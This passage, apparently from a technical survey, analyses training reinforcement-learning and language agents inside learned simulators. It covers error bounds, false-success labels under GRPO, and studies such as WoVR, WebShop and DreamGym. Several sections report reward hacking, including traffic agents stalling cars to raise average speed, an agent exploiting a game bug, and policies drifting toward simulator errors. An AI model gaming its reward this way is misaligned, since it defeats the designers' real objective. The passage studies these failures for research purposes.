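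The table gives the limits when Rmax is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.02. This value of δ means that 1% of the probability is in the wrong place.

| γ | Highest possible value | Reward part | Transition part | Limit on the value error | Lobel and Parr's tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 50.3 |

At γ = 0.9, the lemma guarantees that the chosen policy loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, it guarantees nothing, because its bound is at least 100 and no value could be wrong by more than that.

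The bound is loose partly because its proof counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the real and simulated agents still share, which is at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps. Their bound is the tightest possible for these error sizes, but doubling it to bound the chosen policy's loss still gives about 100.5 out of 100.

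They construct an example that reaches this limit, which shows that no lower limit would hold. In the real environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the simulator, it receives 0.99 per step and has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. At γ = 0.99, the real value is 100 and the simulated value is 49.7. This error wouldn't harm training, because the agent in this example has no choices to make. A simulator leads to a bad policy only if its value errors differ between policies.

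### Why transition errors cost more

The quantity 1 ÷ (1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Reward errors add at most ε at each of those steps, so their total grows in proportion to the horizon. A transition error puts the agent in the wrong state, and every later reward may then be wrong. Such an error can happen at any step in the horizon, and each one can affect the rewards over about one horizon of later steps, so the total grows with the square of the horizon.

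The same pattern appears without discounting. For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma becomes

D ≤ εH + δH(H − 1) ÷ 4

With the same error sizes, the limit for a 10-step episode is 0.1 from rewards and 0.45 from transitions. For a 100-step episode, it is 1 from rewards and 49.5 from transitions. As a share of the highest possible return, the reward part stays at 1%, while the transition part rises from 4.5% to 49.5%.

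*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* concludes that reward error is not severe compared with transition error. That is reasonable if the reward error ε is small relative to the return at stake, but ε may not be relatively small in a task with a sparse reward. The Door Key agent walked in circles because of a reward error of only 0.02 per forward step.

Transition errors may also be harder to reduce. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to predict rewards and next states in an artificial control problem. In their fitted curves, doubling the training data roughly halved the squared error in rewards but cut the squared error in next states by only about 7%. The difference could be because a reward is one number and a state is many. The exact rates depend on the networks and the environment. A language model that writes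 a reward function does not learn from such data, so the comparison provides little evidence about generated rewards.

### When errors wash out and when they lock in

People often estimate the effect of transition errors by multiplying per-step accuracies. In the early text-game test, GPT-4 was 59.9% accurate per step, which gives it a chance of under 1% of getting ten steps right. This calculation is correct if errors are independent, but it measures the simulator's usefulness only if any single error makes the whole simulated run useless.

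Errors are often not independent. If a simulator is always right in six kinds of room and always wrong in four others, and each ten-step episode stays in one kind of room, about 60% of its steps are correct and about 60% of its episodes contain no mistakes. If every episode instead contains four mistakes, per-step accuracy is still 60%, but no episode is entirely correct. An average per-step accuracy of 59.9% is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0% to 59.9% of episodes being entirely correct.

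How much an error lowers the return depends on whether the agent can recover from it. Suppose a simulated corridor goes wrong on 1% of steps, and each error only makes the action fail. An agent that can see its position tries again, so the fastest route to the door returns 0.474 on average in the simulator, against 0.478 in reality. If each error instead permanently removes the key, the average return falls to 0.441, a loss nearly ten times as large from the same error rate.

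Timor and colleagues give this distinction a mathematical form for environments with continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot. Let k be the largest factor by which one step can widen the gap between two nearby states, including the effect of the policy responding differently to each. Their limit on the damage from transition errors is proportional to

1 ÷ ((1 − γ)(1 − γk))

provided that γk is below 1. If k is 0.5, each step halves the gap left by earlier errors. The second bracket never falls below 0.5, so the damage grows only in proportion to the horizon, as it does for reward errors. If k is 1, gaps persist and the growth is quadratic again. Once γk reaches 1, the formula gives no limit at all. That can happen where a tiny difference decides the outcome, as when a robot's finger either catches a handle or just misses it.

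They compared their limit with the actual error in 525 artificial control problems without randomness. The error never exceeded the limit, which in the median case was about 65 times the actual error. In a few cases, though, the error came within 0.1% of the limit. A designer who uses the limit to predict the error will usually greatly overestimate it, but cannot safely ignore the limit.

Reward errors can also average out. Timor and colleagues prove that if a reward contains random noise that averages zero and doesn't depend on what the agent does, the noise doesn't change the average direction of learning in REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm. The noise makes each update less precise, but training on more episodes reduces that effect. More episodes don't remove a bias that depends on the agent's behaviour.

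### Training looks for favourable errors

Multiplying accuracies can underestimate how good a simulator is, while average accuracy can greatly overestimate it because training does not visit states at random.

The corridor has 30 states in which the door is closed, because the agent can be in any of five cells and the key can be in any of those cells or in the agent's hand. With five actions, that makes 150 transitions. Suppose a simulator gets all of them right except that it lets the agent open the door without the key. Five transitions are then wrong, one for each cell where the key might lie, so the simulator is 96.7% accurate. An agent trained in it learns to walk straight to the door and open it, a policy with a return of 0.81 in the simulator and 0 in the real corridor.

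*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives a version of the simulation lemma that weights each error by how often the policy encounters it. An agent that fetches the key never reaches the faulty transition, so the simulator's estimate of its policy's value is exact, whereas an agent that takes the shortcut reaches the fault on its third action. The simulator's accuracy therefore depends on the policy, and training moves towards policies whose value the simulator overestimates.

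Testing a simulator on recorded data can miss this problem. Suppose 0.1% of the recorded steps come from a region where the simulator is always wrong, and a newly trained policy spends 10% of its steps there. The simulator could be 99.9% accurate on the recordings but at most 90% accurate for the policy. The region's share of steps is 100 times larger for the policy than in the recordings. Dann and colleagues call the largest such ratio the coverage constant, which is at least 100 here, and their guarantees weaken in proportion to it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes another version of the lemma that has the same implication but adds a term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

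Errors can also make the simulator too harsh. If the simulated agent can never pick up the key, it will learn nothing useful, and if a good route wrongly appears to fail, it will learn a worse one. These errors can be harder to notice than an imaginary shortcut, which makes a policy fail on its first real trial, because a policy that avoids a good route may work well enough that nobody looks for a better one.

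### Hackable rewards

An agent can exploit a faulty reward function even if every transition is correct. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) introduced the definition of hackability in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and asked when a proxy can avoid ranking any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms and the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the proxy and the owner never rank two sets of rooms in strictly opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms.

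Most reinforcement-learning policies choose actions partly at random, at least during training, and this randomness removes this protection. Compare a robot that cleans the attic 90% of the time and otherwise cleans nothing with a robot that always cleans only the kitchen. The owner values the two rooms equally, so the attic robot is worth 0.9 to the owner and the kitchen robot 1. The proxy gives them 0.9 and 0, so it ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can be any mixture of actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not change this result.

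Practically every generated reward is therefore hackable, including harmless ones such as the corridor reward with a single key bonus, so the definition is a poor pass-or-fail test. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls Skalse and colleagues' condition for a safe proxy too restrictive and proposes a different definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates formally. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that is best under the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward.

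If the reference policy sometimes opens the door, this definition counts the corridor reward with the repeated key bonus as hackable, because the best policy under that reward never opens the door. It doesn't count the reward with the single bonus as hackable. The definition matches a designer's concerns better, but applying it requires knowing the best policy under the proxy, which usually means training first.

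### Hacking that appears as agents improve

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxy rewards by hand for four simulated tasks: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy, mainly varying the size of the neural network, and scored the policies with a separate true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, the fall was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour.

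In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true reward penalised long average journey times, while the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the stopped cars unable to complete their journeys.

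A designer who tested only the small networks would have approved this proxy. Its correlation with the true reward was negative, so checking the correlation would have exposed the fault. This check is not reliable in general, because Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking where the correlation was clearly positive. In Riverraid, longer training had a similar effect to larger networks elsewhere. The true reward rose at first and then declined under a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement.

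Some of these verdicts depend on whose objective is treated as the true one. In the insulin task, the proxy measured medical risk and the true reward was the patient's expected costs, so the agents said to have hacked the proxy were giving safer but more expensive treatment. The sudden changes are harder to dismiss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward corresponds to real quality early in training but no longer does once the outputs become unlike those used to build the proxy.

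Another Riverraid proxy rewarded agents for surviving and for shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. The bug was a transition error that the proxy gave agents an incentive to exploit. The reward function correctly recorded that the plane had survived without shooting.

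### Accurate predictions and good policies

Researchers usually train a transition model to predict the next state as accurately as possible and hope that it will also be useful for training a policy or planning. Lambert and colleagues named the gap between these aims "objective mismatch" in 2020. They found that a model's likelihood on one-step predictions did not always correlate with how well a controller using the model performed.

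Dann and colleagues illustrate the mismatch between prediction accuracy and policy evaluation with a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts what the agent will see very badly, but it still gives every policy the correct value. A simulator of limited size that models the static may have less capacity left for the parts of the room that affect a policy's value.

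They propose to train the simulator against the policies that will use it. Their objective is to choose the simulator that minimises

the largest |real value − simulated value| over all policies

Nobody can check every policy, so they turn the search into another reinforcement-learning problem. An agent acts in the real environment and receives the simulator's one-step prediction error as its reward. It therefore learns to go where the simulator is most wrong. Under a smoothness assumption, the highest return this agent can achieve, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on the value error for every policy. The practical algorithm repeats three steps:

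1. Train a neural network, called a critic, to tell real next states from predicted ones.
2. Update the simulator to reduce the differences that the critic has found.
3. Collect more real transitions in places where the differences are still large.

Their simplest demonstration is a flat area divided down the middle by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent starts on the left and has to reach the right. In front of the gap and inside it, a strong wind pushes the agent downwards. The first recordings come from random actions at random starting points, and few of them involve the gap. A simulator trained on them would probably predict that an agent heading right moves right everywhere, which is correct for most of the area but wrong at the gap, which every successful route must cross. The critic found large errors there, the next rounds of data collection concentrated on the windy region, and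 the final simulator reproduced the wind.

On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction errors in the most sensitive regions, such as the moment a foot touches the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076. Someone choosing between the simulators by average accuracy would have picked the wrong one. However, the baseline learned only from the initial recordings, so some of the improvement may come from the method's more varied data.

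In a more demanding test, Dann and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return in the real versions of four tasks. Policies failed on three of the four when their simulators had been trained for accurate prediction on data from an agent seeking ordinary reward. Both methods used a million steps in the real environment, which is usually enough to train a good policy directly on tasks this simple, so any saving in real steps would come from reusing the simulator for many policies. The simulators were small neural networks, and the paper leaves generative language models to future work. A designer with no real environment to sample from could not use the method.

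### Hallucinated success in WoVR

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to large video models. Its policies control robot arms from camera images and written instructions, and its simulator is a video generator with about 5 billion parameters that predicts the next frames from the robot's actions. A separate classifier uses the predicted frames to determine whether the task has succeeded. If the simulator shows the gripper closing on an object that it would really have missed, the classifier can't detect the error from those frames, and the policy receives a reward for missing.

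Jiang and colleagues call such systematic mismatches hallucinations. They give two reasons why these get worse: the simulator builds on its own earlier frames, and as the policy changes it takes actions that were rare in the simulator's training data. WoVR has three remedies:

- **A steadier simulator.** The first real frame of the episode stays in the simulator's input throughout, which keeps the scene from drifting. During training, the researchers add slight noise to the recent frames so that the simulator learns to cope with imperfect input.
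- **Shorter predictions.** Some simulated episodes begin from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so that errors have less time to build up before the decisive moment.
- **Fresh recordings.** After a period of training in the simulator, the improved policy performs more episodes in the real environment, and the researchers retrain the simulator on the results.

WoVR was tested on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in an ordinary physics simulator, which served as the real environment. Each method could use 2,500 LIBERO episodes per group of tasks. The starting policies had seen a single demonstration and succeeded 40.5% of the time. Direct reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains policies in a video model without WoVR's safeguards, raised it to 50.9%, and WoVR raised it to 69.5%. On a physical Franka robot arm,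 with 30 trials for each of three tasks, WoVR raised the success rate from 51% to 80%, compared with about 64% for WMPO. On a less precise arm, WoVR raised it from 16% to 29%.

Removing parts of the system on two of the four LIBERO groups shows how much each contributed.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% |
| Simulator trained on 1,500 episodes from the starting policy | 75.8% |
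| The same, with 2,500 episodes from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 episodes plus 1,000 from the improved policy, no shortened predictions | 79.7% |
| Full WoVR | 82.5% |

A thousand extra episodes from the starting policy added 1.7 percentage points, while a thousand from the improved policy added 6.7. This difference supports the view that a simulator needs to be accurate in the states the current policy visits. However, most of the total gain came before either set of extra episodes, so a stable video model and shorter predictions were enough for a large improvement on these tasks.

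Jiang and colleagues ran the policy in the real environment during training because the simulated success rate alone looked like steady progress. The training curves show the policy exploiting the simulator. Before the researchers retrained the simulator, success in simulated episodes could keep rising while success in the real environment lagged behind. The gap narrowed afterwards. They give no theoretical limit on how far a policy trained this way can fall short of the best one, and they have not yet shown that the remedies work for much longer tasks or for mobile robots.

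## What happens when agents train inside a language-model simulator

WoVR used a separate classifier to decide whether its robots had succeeded, but when a language agent practises in a language-model simulator, the simulator itself often decides at the end whether the agent completed the task. A wrong verdict produces a wrong reward, and the harm this does to training depends on how the learning algorithm uses rewards.

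### How one wrong label changes a group

Many researchers train language agents with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, often eight, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. The effect is larger when the advantage is further from 0. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the agent learns nothing from their outcomes.

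Suppose an agent fails a task eight times, but the simulator labels one of the failures a success. That attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The false success then has an advantage of +2.65, and the other attempts have −0.38 each. With correct labels, all eight advantages would have been 0, so a single wrong label makes the agent more likely to repeat a failed attempt.

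If the simulator labels all eight failures as successes, the rewards are equal again and every advantage is 0, so eight identical errors do less damage than one.

A false success also has more influence on training when it is the only success in its group. In a group with four real successes and four failures, the correct advantages are +1 and −1. If the simulator labels one of the failures a success, that attempt and the four real successes each get +0.77. A false success that is the only success in a group of eight gets +2.65. False successes therefore influence training most on tasks that the agent cannot yet do. A real first success on such a task would get the same +2.65, and the algorithm has no way to distinguish it from a false one.

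A simulator that gives partial credit can mislead training even if it ranks the attempts correctly. For example, if three attempts deserve rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, the mean is 0.6 and the middle attempt should get a positive advantage. If the simulator gives it 0.2 instead, the mean falls to 0.4 and the attempt's advantage becomes negative.

### Simulated and executable training in WebShop

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, measured these effects in WebShop, where an agent searches a catalogue and buys a product that matches a request. WebShop is an imitation online shop run by a program, so it can serve as the executable environment. The simulator, the fine-tuned Qwen model from *From Word to World*, often invented search results. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement, including options such as size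 and colour.

The agent was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Each GRPO update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The researchers tested every policy on the same 200 tasks in the executable shop. After 120 updates, the agent trained in the simulator succeeded on 51.5% of these tasks, and the agent trained in the executable shop succeeded on 65.0%. The researchers also tried several ways of combining the two kinds of training.

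| Training schedule | Executable groups by update 150 | Success at update 90 | At update 120 | At update 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable only | 2,400 | 66.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| Simulator only | 0 | 41.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Random half executable from the start | 1,200 | 53.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Executable for 75 updates, then simulator | 1,200 | 56.5% | 57.0% | 58.5% |
| Simulator for 75 updates, then executable | 1,200 | 59.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
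| Executable for 30 updates, then a falling executable share | 1,440 | 57.5% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| Executable for 30 updates, then a rising executable share | 1,440 | 62.5% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| Executable for 30 updates, then a random half | 1,440 | 59.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |

In all five of Mao and colleagues' evaluations, the agent trained only in the simulator scored lower than the agent trained only in the executable environment, by 3.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Agents trained on any of the three schedules that began with 30 updates in the executable environment and then mixed the two sources ended with higher scores than both.

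The evidence that mixing beats executable training is weaker than the last column suggests. The executable-only agent had already reached 66.0% at update 90, when it had used the same 1,440 executable groups as the mixed schedules, so stopping there would have saved just as much execution. The best mixed schedule finished at 68.5%, solving only five more of the 200 tasks. Each schedule also had only one training run, and the best mixed schedule had been at 52.5% just 30 updates before it finished, so another run could easily change the order.

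Wrong rewards seem to explain much of the simulator's disadvantage. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues trained one policy for 30 more updates in two ways, both using simulated pages. The policy reached 51.0% with the simulator's rewards and 60.0% with rewards from the executable shop.

### Mostly false successes

Nine policies from different stages and methods of training each made eight simulated attempts at each of 128 tasks. Replaying the actions from all 9,216 episodes in the executable shop showed that the simulator had mislabelled between 4.4% and 14.0% of each policy's episodes. Of the 938 errors, 772 were false successes.

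The errors occurred in 434 of the 1,152 groups, and correcting them changed the advantages in 422. In the other 12, the simulator had mislabelled all eight attempts in the same direction. Correcting only the false successes removed 72% to 90% of the total difference between the original and corrected advantages, depending on the policy.

In one of the groups where nothing changed, the task was to buy grey, medium-size women's shorts with elastic closure and faux fur for under $60. The simulator marked all eight attempts as successes, but the executable shop rejected all eight. A single error did more harm on another task, which asked for a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood. One attempt bought a children's protein shake after twice clicking on a "3.5 ounce" option that the page did not list. The simulator accepted the purchase, which gave the attempt an advantage of +0.24 instead of the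 −1.64 it would have had with the correct labels.

False successes became more common as the agent trained in the simulator, rising from 37 per 1,024 episodes after 30 updates to 118 after 60 and 131 after 75. False failures rose only from 8 to 12. The increase in false successes is probably only partly due to the agent completing more purchases and so having more chances to receive one. Between updates 30 and 60, the agent's success rate in the executable shop grew by a factor of 1.6, while false successes grew by a factor of 3.2. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks and sampling settings, but it is what one would expect if training was moving the policy towards behaviour that the simulator wrongly counts as successful.

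### Choosing which groups to check

Replaying every simulated episode would use up most of the execution that the simulator was meant to save. Mao and colleagues therefore developed a rule for choosing four of the 16 groups in each update:

1. A small text classifier estimates the probability that each simulated episode would succeed in the executable shop.
2. A program uses those probabilities to draw 128 possible sets of correct labels for each group.
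3. The program calculates how much each set would change the group's advantages, and averages the results.
4. The executable shop replays the four groups with the highest averages, and its labels replace the simulator's.

Under this rule, a group with mixed results and one doubtful label is usually a better choice to check than a group of eight reported successes that the classifier flags as doubtful, even though the second group has more suspected errors. Checking the second group will probably turn all eight successes into failures, which leaves every advantage at 0.

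The researchers took a policy that had trained in the simulator for 75 updates and trained it for another 45 with each method of checking. With the rule, the policy succeeded on 61.0% of the 200 test tasks, compared with 59.5% when they checked the groups with the most predicted errors and 53.5% when they checked groups chosen at random. On another 500 tasks, the success rates were 62.0%, 58.2% and 55.0%.

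The rule's 7.5-point advantage over random checks may partly reflect an unlucky random run. When Mao and colleagues checked four groups per update, random choice reached 53.5%, compared with 62.0% for two groups and 58.5% for eight. There is no obvious reason why four random checks should be worse than two, so the 53.5% is probably partly due to chance. With two groups, random choice also beat the rule, which reached 59.5%. In the only comparison with three training runs per method, which started from an untrained policy, the rule was ahead of random checks in all three runs, by an average of 2.5 points on the 200 tasks and 3.0 on the 500.

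The researchers also specified one comparison in advance and held out 500 tasks for it. This comparison used a variant of GRPO that rescales the simulator's scores. The rule led 66.4% to 64.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Together, these results support a small benefit from choosing the checks carefully.

Building the classifier's training set meant replaying 13,248 episodes in the executable shop, which took up to 99,197 actions, nearly three times as many as the checks in one full training run. But one classifier can serve many runs, and a version trained on only 1,024 episodes did at least as well in the one run that used it. A much larger neural network was 17 percentage points more accurate than a text classifier trained on the same labels, but the agent trained using the larger network did worse. This comparison also had only one run per classifier.

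### When the simulator is too strict

False failures can be a bigger problem than false successes. Mao and colleagues replayed simulated episodes from ALFWorld, a household text game, and found 97 false failures and 45 false successes. False failures discourage behaviour that works. If an agent completes a task eight times and the simulator rejects one attempt, that attempt gets a normalised reward of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38.

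The rule for choosing checks can find errors in either direction. Applied to the ALFWorld episodes with the classifier from WebShop, it picked groups whose advantage changed by an average of 0.42, compared with 0.32 for groups picked by predicted error and 0.23 for random ones. The researchers did not train an agent in ALFWorld with these checks, so the benefit for the final policy is unknown.

In an extreme case, on three tasks from Agent World Model, the collection of generated code environments, a language-model judge and the environments' own success checks disagreed about 1,147 of 1,152 episodes. Yet in 139 of the 144 groups, each method gave the same reward to all eight attempts, so the advantages were 0 under both. Both methods made mistakes. In one task the judge accepted registrations that clashed with an existing booking, and in another the success check required a change even though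 the goal had already been met.

### Results that favour simulation

Three other studies report that agents trained in a simulator did at least as well as agents trained in the real environment. All three tested the finished agents on the actual benchmarks, so a lenient simulator could not have inflated the final scores.

To build a system called Simia, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 30,000 office episodes that language models had invented from 76 recorded example tasks. They then trained the model with GRPO for 64 steps on tasks involving one office application. In one version, the model used the real software environment. In the other, OpenAI's o4-mini simulated the environment and decided whether each attempt had succeeded, so this stage used no new real data.

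| Agent | Success on two-application tasks | Success on three-application tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Trained in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Trained in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues attribute the simulator's advantage to its error messages. When an agent tried to schedule a meeting at an unsuitable time, the real environment returned a short, fixed message, while the o4-mini simulator returned one specifying that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The agent could then correct its plan and earn the reward. In this case, training in the simulator worked better partly because it did not copy the real environment exactly.

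The gain is encouraging but small. Almost all the percentages the paper reports are multiples of 1/51 or 1/55, which suggests that the two test sets had 51 and 55 tasks. If so, the agent trained in the simulator solved two more tasks in one set and about three more in the other.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, using a system called DreamGym. Its simulator is a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Before predicting what happens next, the model looks up similar recorded steps and reasons about the action. It also invents variations of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because GRPO learns the most from those.

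The researchers trained three agent models with GRPO and with PPO, then tested them on WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites. The table shows the average success rate over the six combinations of model and algorithm.

| Training | Real steps taken by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
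| Simulator | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Simulator, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

The simulator-only agents performed about as well as those trained in the real WebShop, but in ALFWorld all six did worse than their counterparts. Chen and colleagues describe them as on par in both. The simulator-only agents did better on WebArena-Lite, where the real environment was hard to use because the researchers could run only four servers, some episodes failed to execute, and the benchmark's success check was sometimes wrong. In their text, Chen and colleagues report success rates above 30% for the simulator-only agents, but their detailed results range from 9.1% to 14.5%.

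The zero in the table counts only steps taken by the agent. The simulator was trained on 3,600 recorded episodes in WebShop, 5,200 in ALFWorld and 4,800 in WebArena. At about ten steps per episode, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment. In many cases these recordings already existed, so the method could still greatly reduce the number of new real steps needed, but it requires substantial real data.

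Part of DreamGym's performance also comes from its invented tasks, which give the agent more suitable practice. Without them, success in WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%.

Chen and colleagues also prove that an agent improves in the real environment by at least as much as it improves in the simulator, minus penalties for large changes to the policy and for simulator error. Like the simulation lemma, this bound guarantees nothing at γ = 0.99 if the simulator puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place, so the case for DreamGym depends on its experiments.

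### Simulators that make the task harder

The Qwen Team used its simulator to create conditions that are rare in the real environment. In the main search experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, an agent with 35 billion parameters trained in 1,000 fictional worlds. Each had a database of invented facts, such as a smartphone market ranking for 2029, so the agent had to search rather than answer from memory. The simulator also had instructions to "tease information without fully answering" in the search results, so the agent had to open pages to find the details.

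The researchers tested the agent on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that involve collecting facts from the real web into a table. They measured F1, which combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries it finds. F1 rose from 34.0 to 50.3 over the first 60 steps of simulated training. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same number of steps.

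The agent trained in the simulator went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the agent trained on live search dropped to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information. The experiment supports designing practice that requires a particular skill. It does not test whether an accurate copy of a search engine trains agents as well as the original, because the simulator deliberately differed from real search and the training tasks also differed.

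Another experiment in the same paper is a reason for caution about the lead over live search. The Qwen Team trained the same starting model only to predict what environments return, without letting it search. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, slightly above the score for 60 steps of live-search training. Live search may have needed more than 60 steps to show its full benefit.

Training in a simulator that had no special instructions did little for agents that use software tools. Their success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on the Tool Decathlon benchmark and rose from 21.5% to 24.6% on MCPMark. The Qwen Team then gave the simulator a summary of each environment's hidden state, the conditions for success and instructions to introduce difficulties such as errors and incomplete results. Success rates rose to 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark. The experiment does not show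 how much of the gain came from better information and how much from the added difficulties, and it did not include a comparison with training on real tools.

A better simulator produced a better agent in a test on OpenClaw, a platform for everyday computer tasks such as sorting email and managing files. The team created 4,000 simulated environments from a small number of real episodes and trained the same agent with each of two simulators. With Qwen-AgentWorld, the agent's scores on two benchmarks rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model that predicts environments less accurately, the first score rose to 66.7 and the second slipped to 47.8. The agent took no real steps during training, but the Qwen-AgentWorld simulator had learned from more than 10 million recorded episodes in other environments.

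### A simulated user who is too predictable

An agent can overfit to a simulator even when its rewards are correct. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents in generated code environments. A real database carried out each request, and the reward depended on whether the final records matched the correct ones. The only simulated part was the customer, played by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2.

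Temperature controls how much a language model's wording varies. An agent trained with a highly predictable simulated customer, set to a temperature of 0.1, learned faster and earned more reward in training than an agent whose customer had a temperature of 1.0. However, its performance on τ²-Bench, a separate customer-service benchmark, deteriorated, and the agent trained with the more varied customer did better on that benchmark.

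Zeng and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn phrases that get extra hints or favourable replies from one simulated customer. Raising the temperature makes these phrases less reliable by varying the replies, but the same model still plays every customer. The main tests of their agents also used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, so their best agent's 79.5% success rate may not hold with customers who behave differently.

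### Why the results differ

The simulator faced a harder comparison in some studies than in others. Mao and colleagues gave both agents the same tasks and the same number of updates, and their executable shop was fast and reliable, so the simulator's only advantage was cost. DreamGym had its clearest success against a real environment that the researchers could barely run. Simia's simulator gave more helpful error messages than the original environment, and Qwen-AgentWorld's was designed to make search harder. When DreamGym's simulator was compared with a real environment that worked well, the agents trained in the simulator were usually somewhat worse too.

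A simulator can also get many details wrong without affecting what the agent learns. In a separate sample of 512 WebShop episodes, Mao and colleagues found that the options on the page differed from the real ones at some point in 456, but the final label was wrong in only 11. Conversely, a prediction can closely match the real page but lead the agent to the wrong action because it leaves out the one product the agent needs. Li and colleagues describe work on such predictions in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*.

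Timing matters because the number of false successes can grow during training. A limited period in the simulator may teach useful skills before the agent learns to exploit many errors, and later practice in the real environment can correct some bad habits. DreamGym's agents did best on average with this sequence. In the WebShop study, 75 updates in the simulator followed by 75 in the executable shop ended at 62.5%, one point below training entirely in the executable shop, with half as many executable groups. However, the best WebShop schedules started in the executable shop, so it is unclear which should come first.

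It is also unclear whether the simulators in the favourable studies made fewer harmful errors than the one in WebShop. The benchmark scores in those studies show that the agents improved, but not how many simulated successes were false. Researchers could count these false successes for Simia and DreamGym by replaying simulated episodes in the original environments. Qwen-AgentWorld's fictional worlds have no original environment, so researchers could only check whether each verdict agrees with the invented database.

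## Testing a simulated environment against the real one

Replaying simulated episodes in the real environment is one of four ways to test a simulator against it. The table orders them by how directly they show whether an agent trained in the simulator will work in the real environment. The later tests usually take more resources, and a simulator with a serious fault can pass any of the four.

| Test | Measure | Main cost | A fault it can miss |
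|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out transitions | How closely predictions match recorded real steps | Recordings kept aside for testing | An error in situations missing from the recordings |
| Replay | How often actions chosen in the simulator also succeed in the real system | A real system that can return to the same starting state | A good route that the simulator wrongly blocks |
| Ranking | Whether simulated and real scores put several policies in the same order | Enough real trials to score every policy | A loophole that none of those policies uses |
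| Training | The real score of a policy trained only in the simulator | A full training run and then real trials | Bad behaviour that the real score ignores |

### Held-out transitions

Held-out transitions are recorded steps from the real environment that were not used to build the simulator. The tester gives the simulator the recorded history and action, then compares its prediction with what happened. Most accuracy figures for language-model simulators come from such tests.

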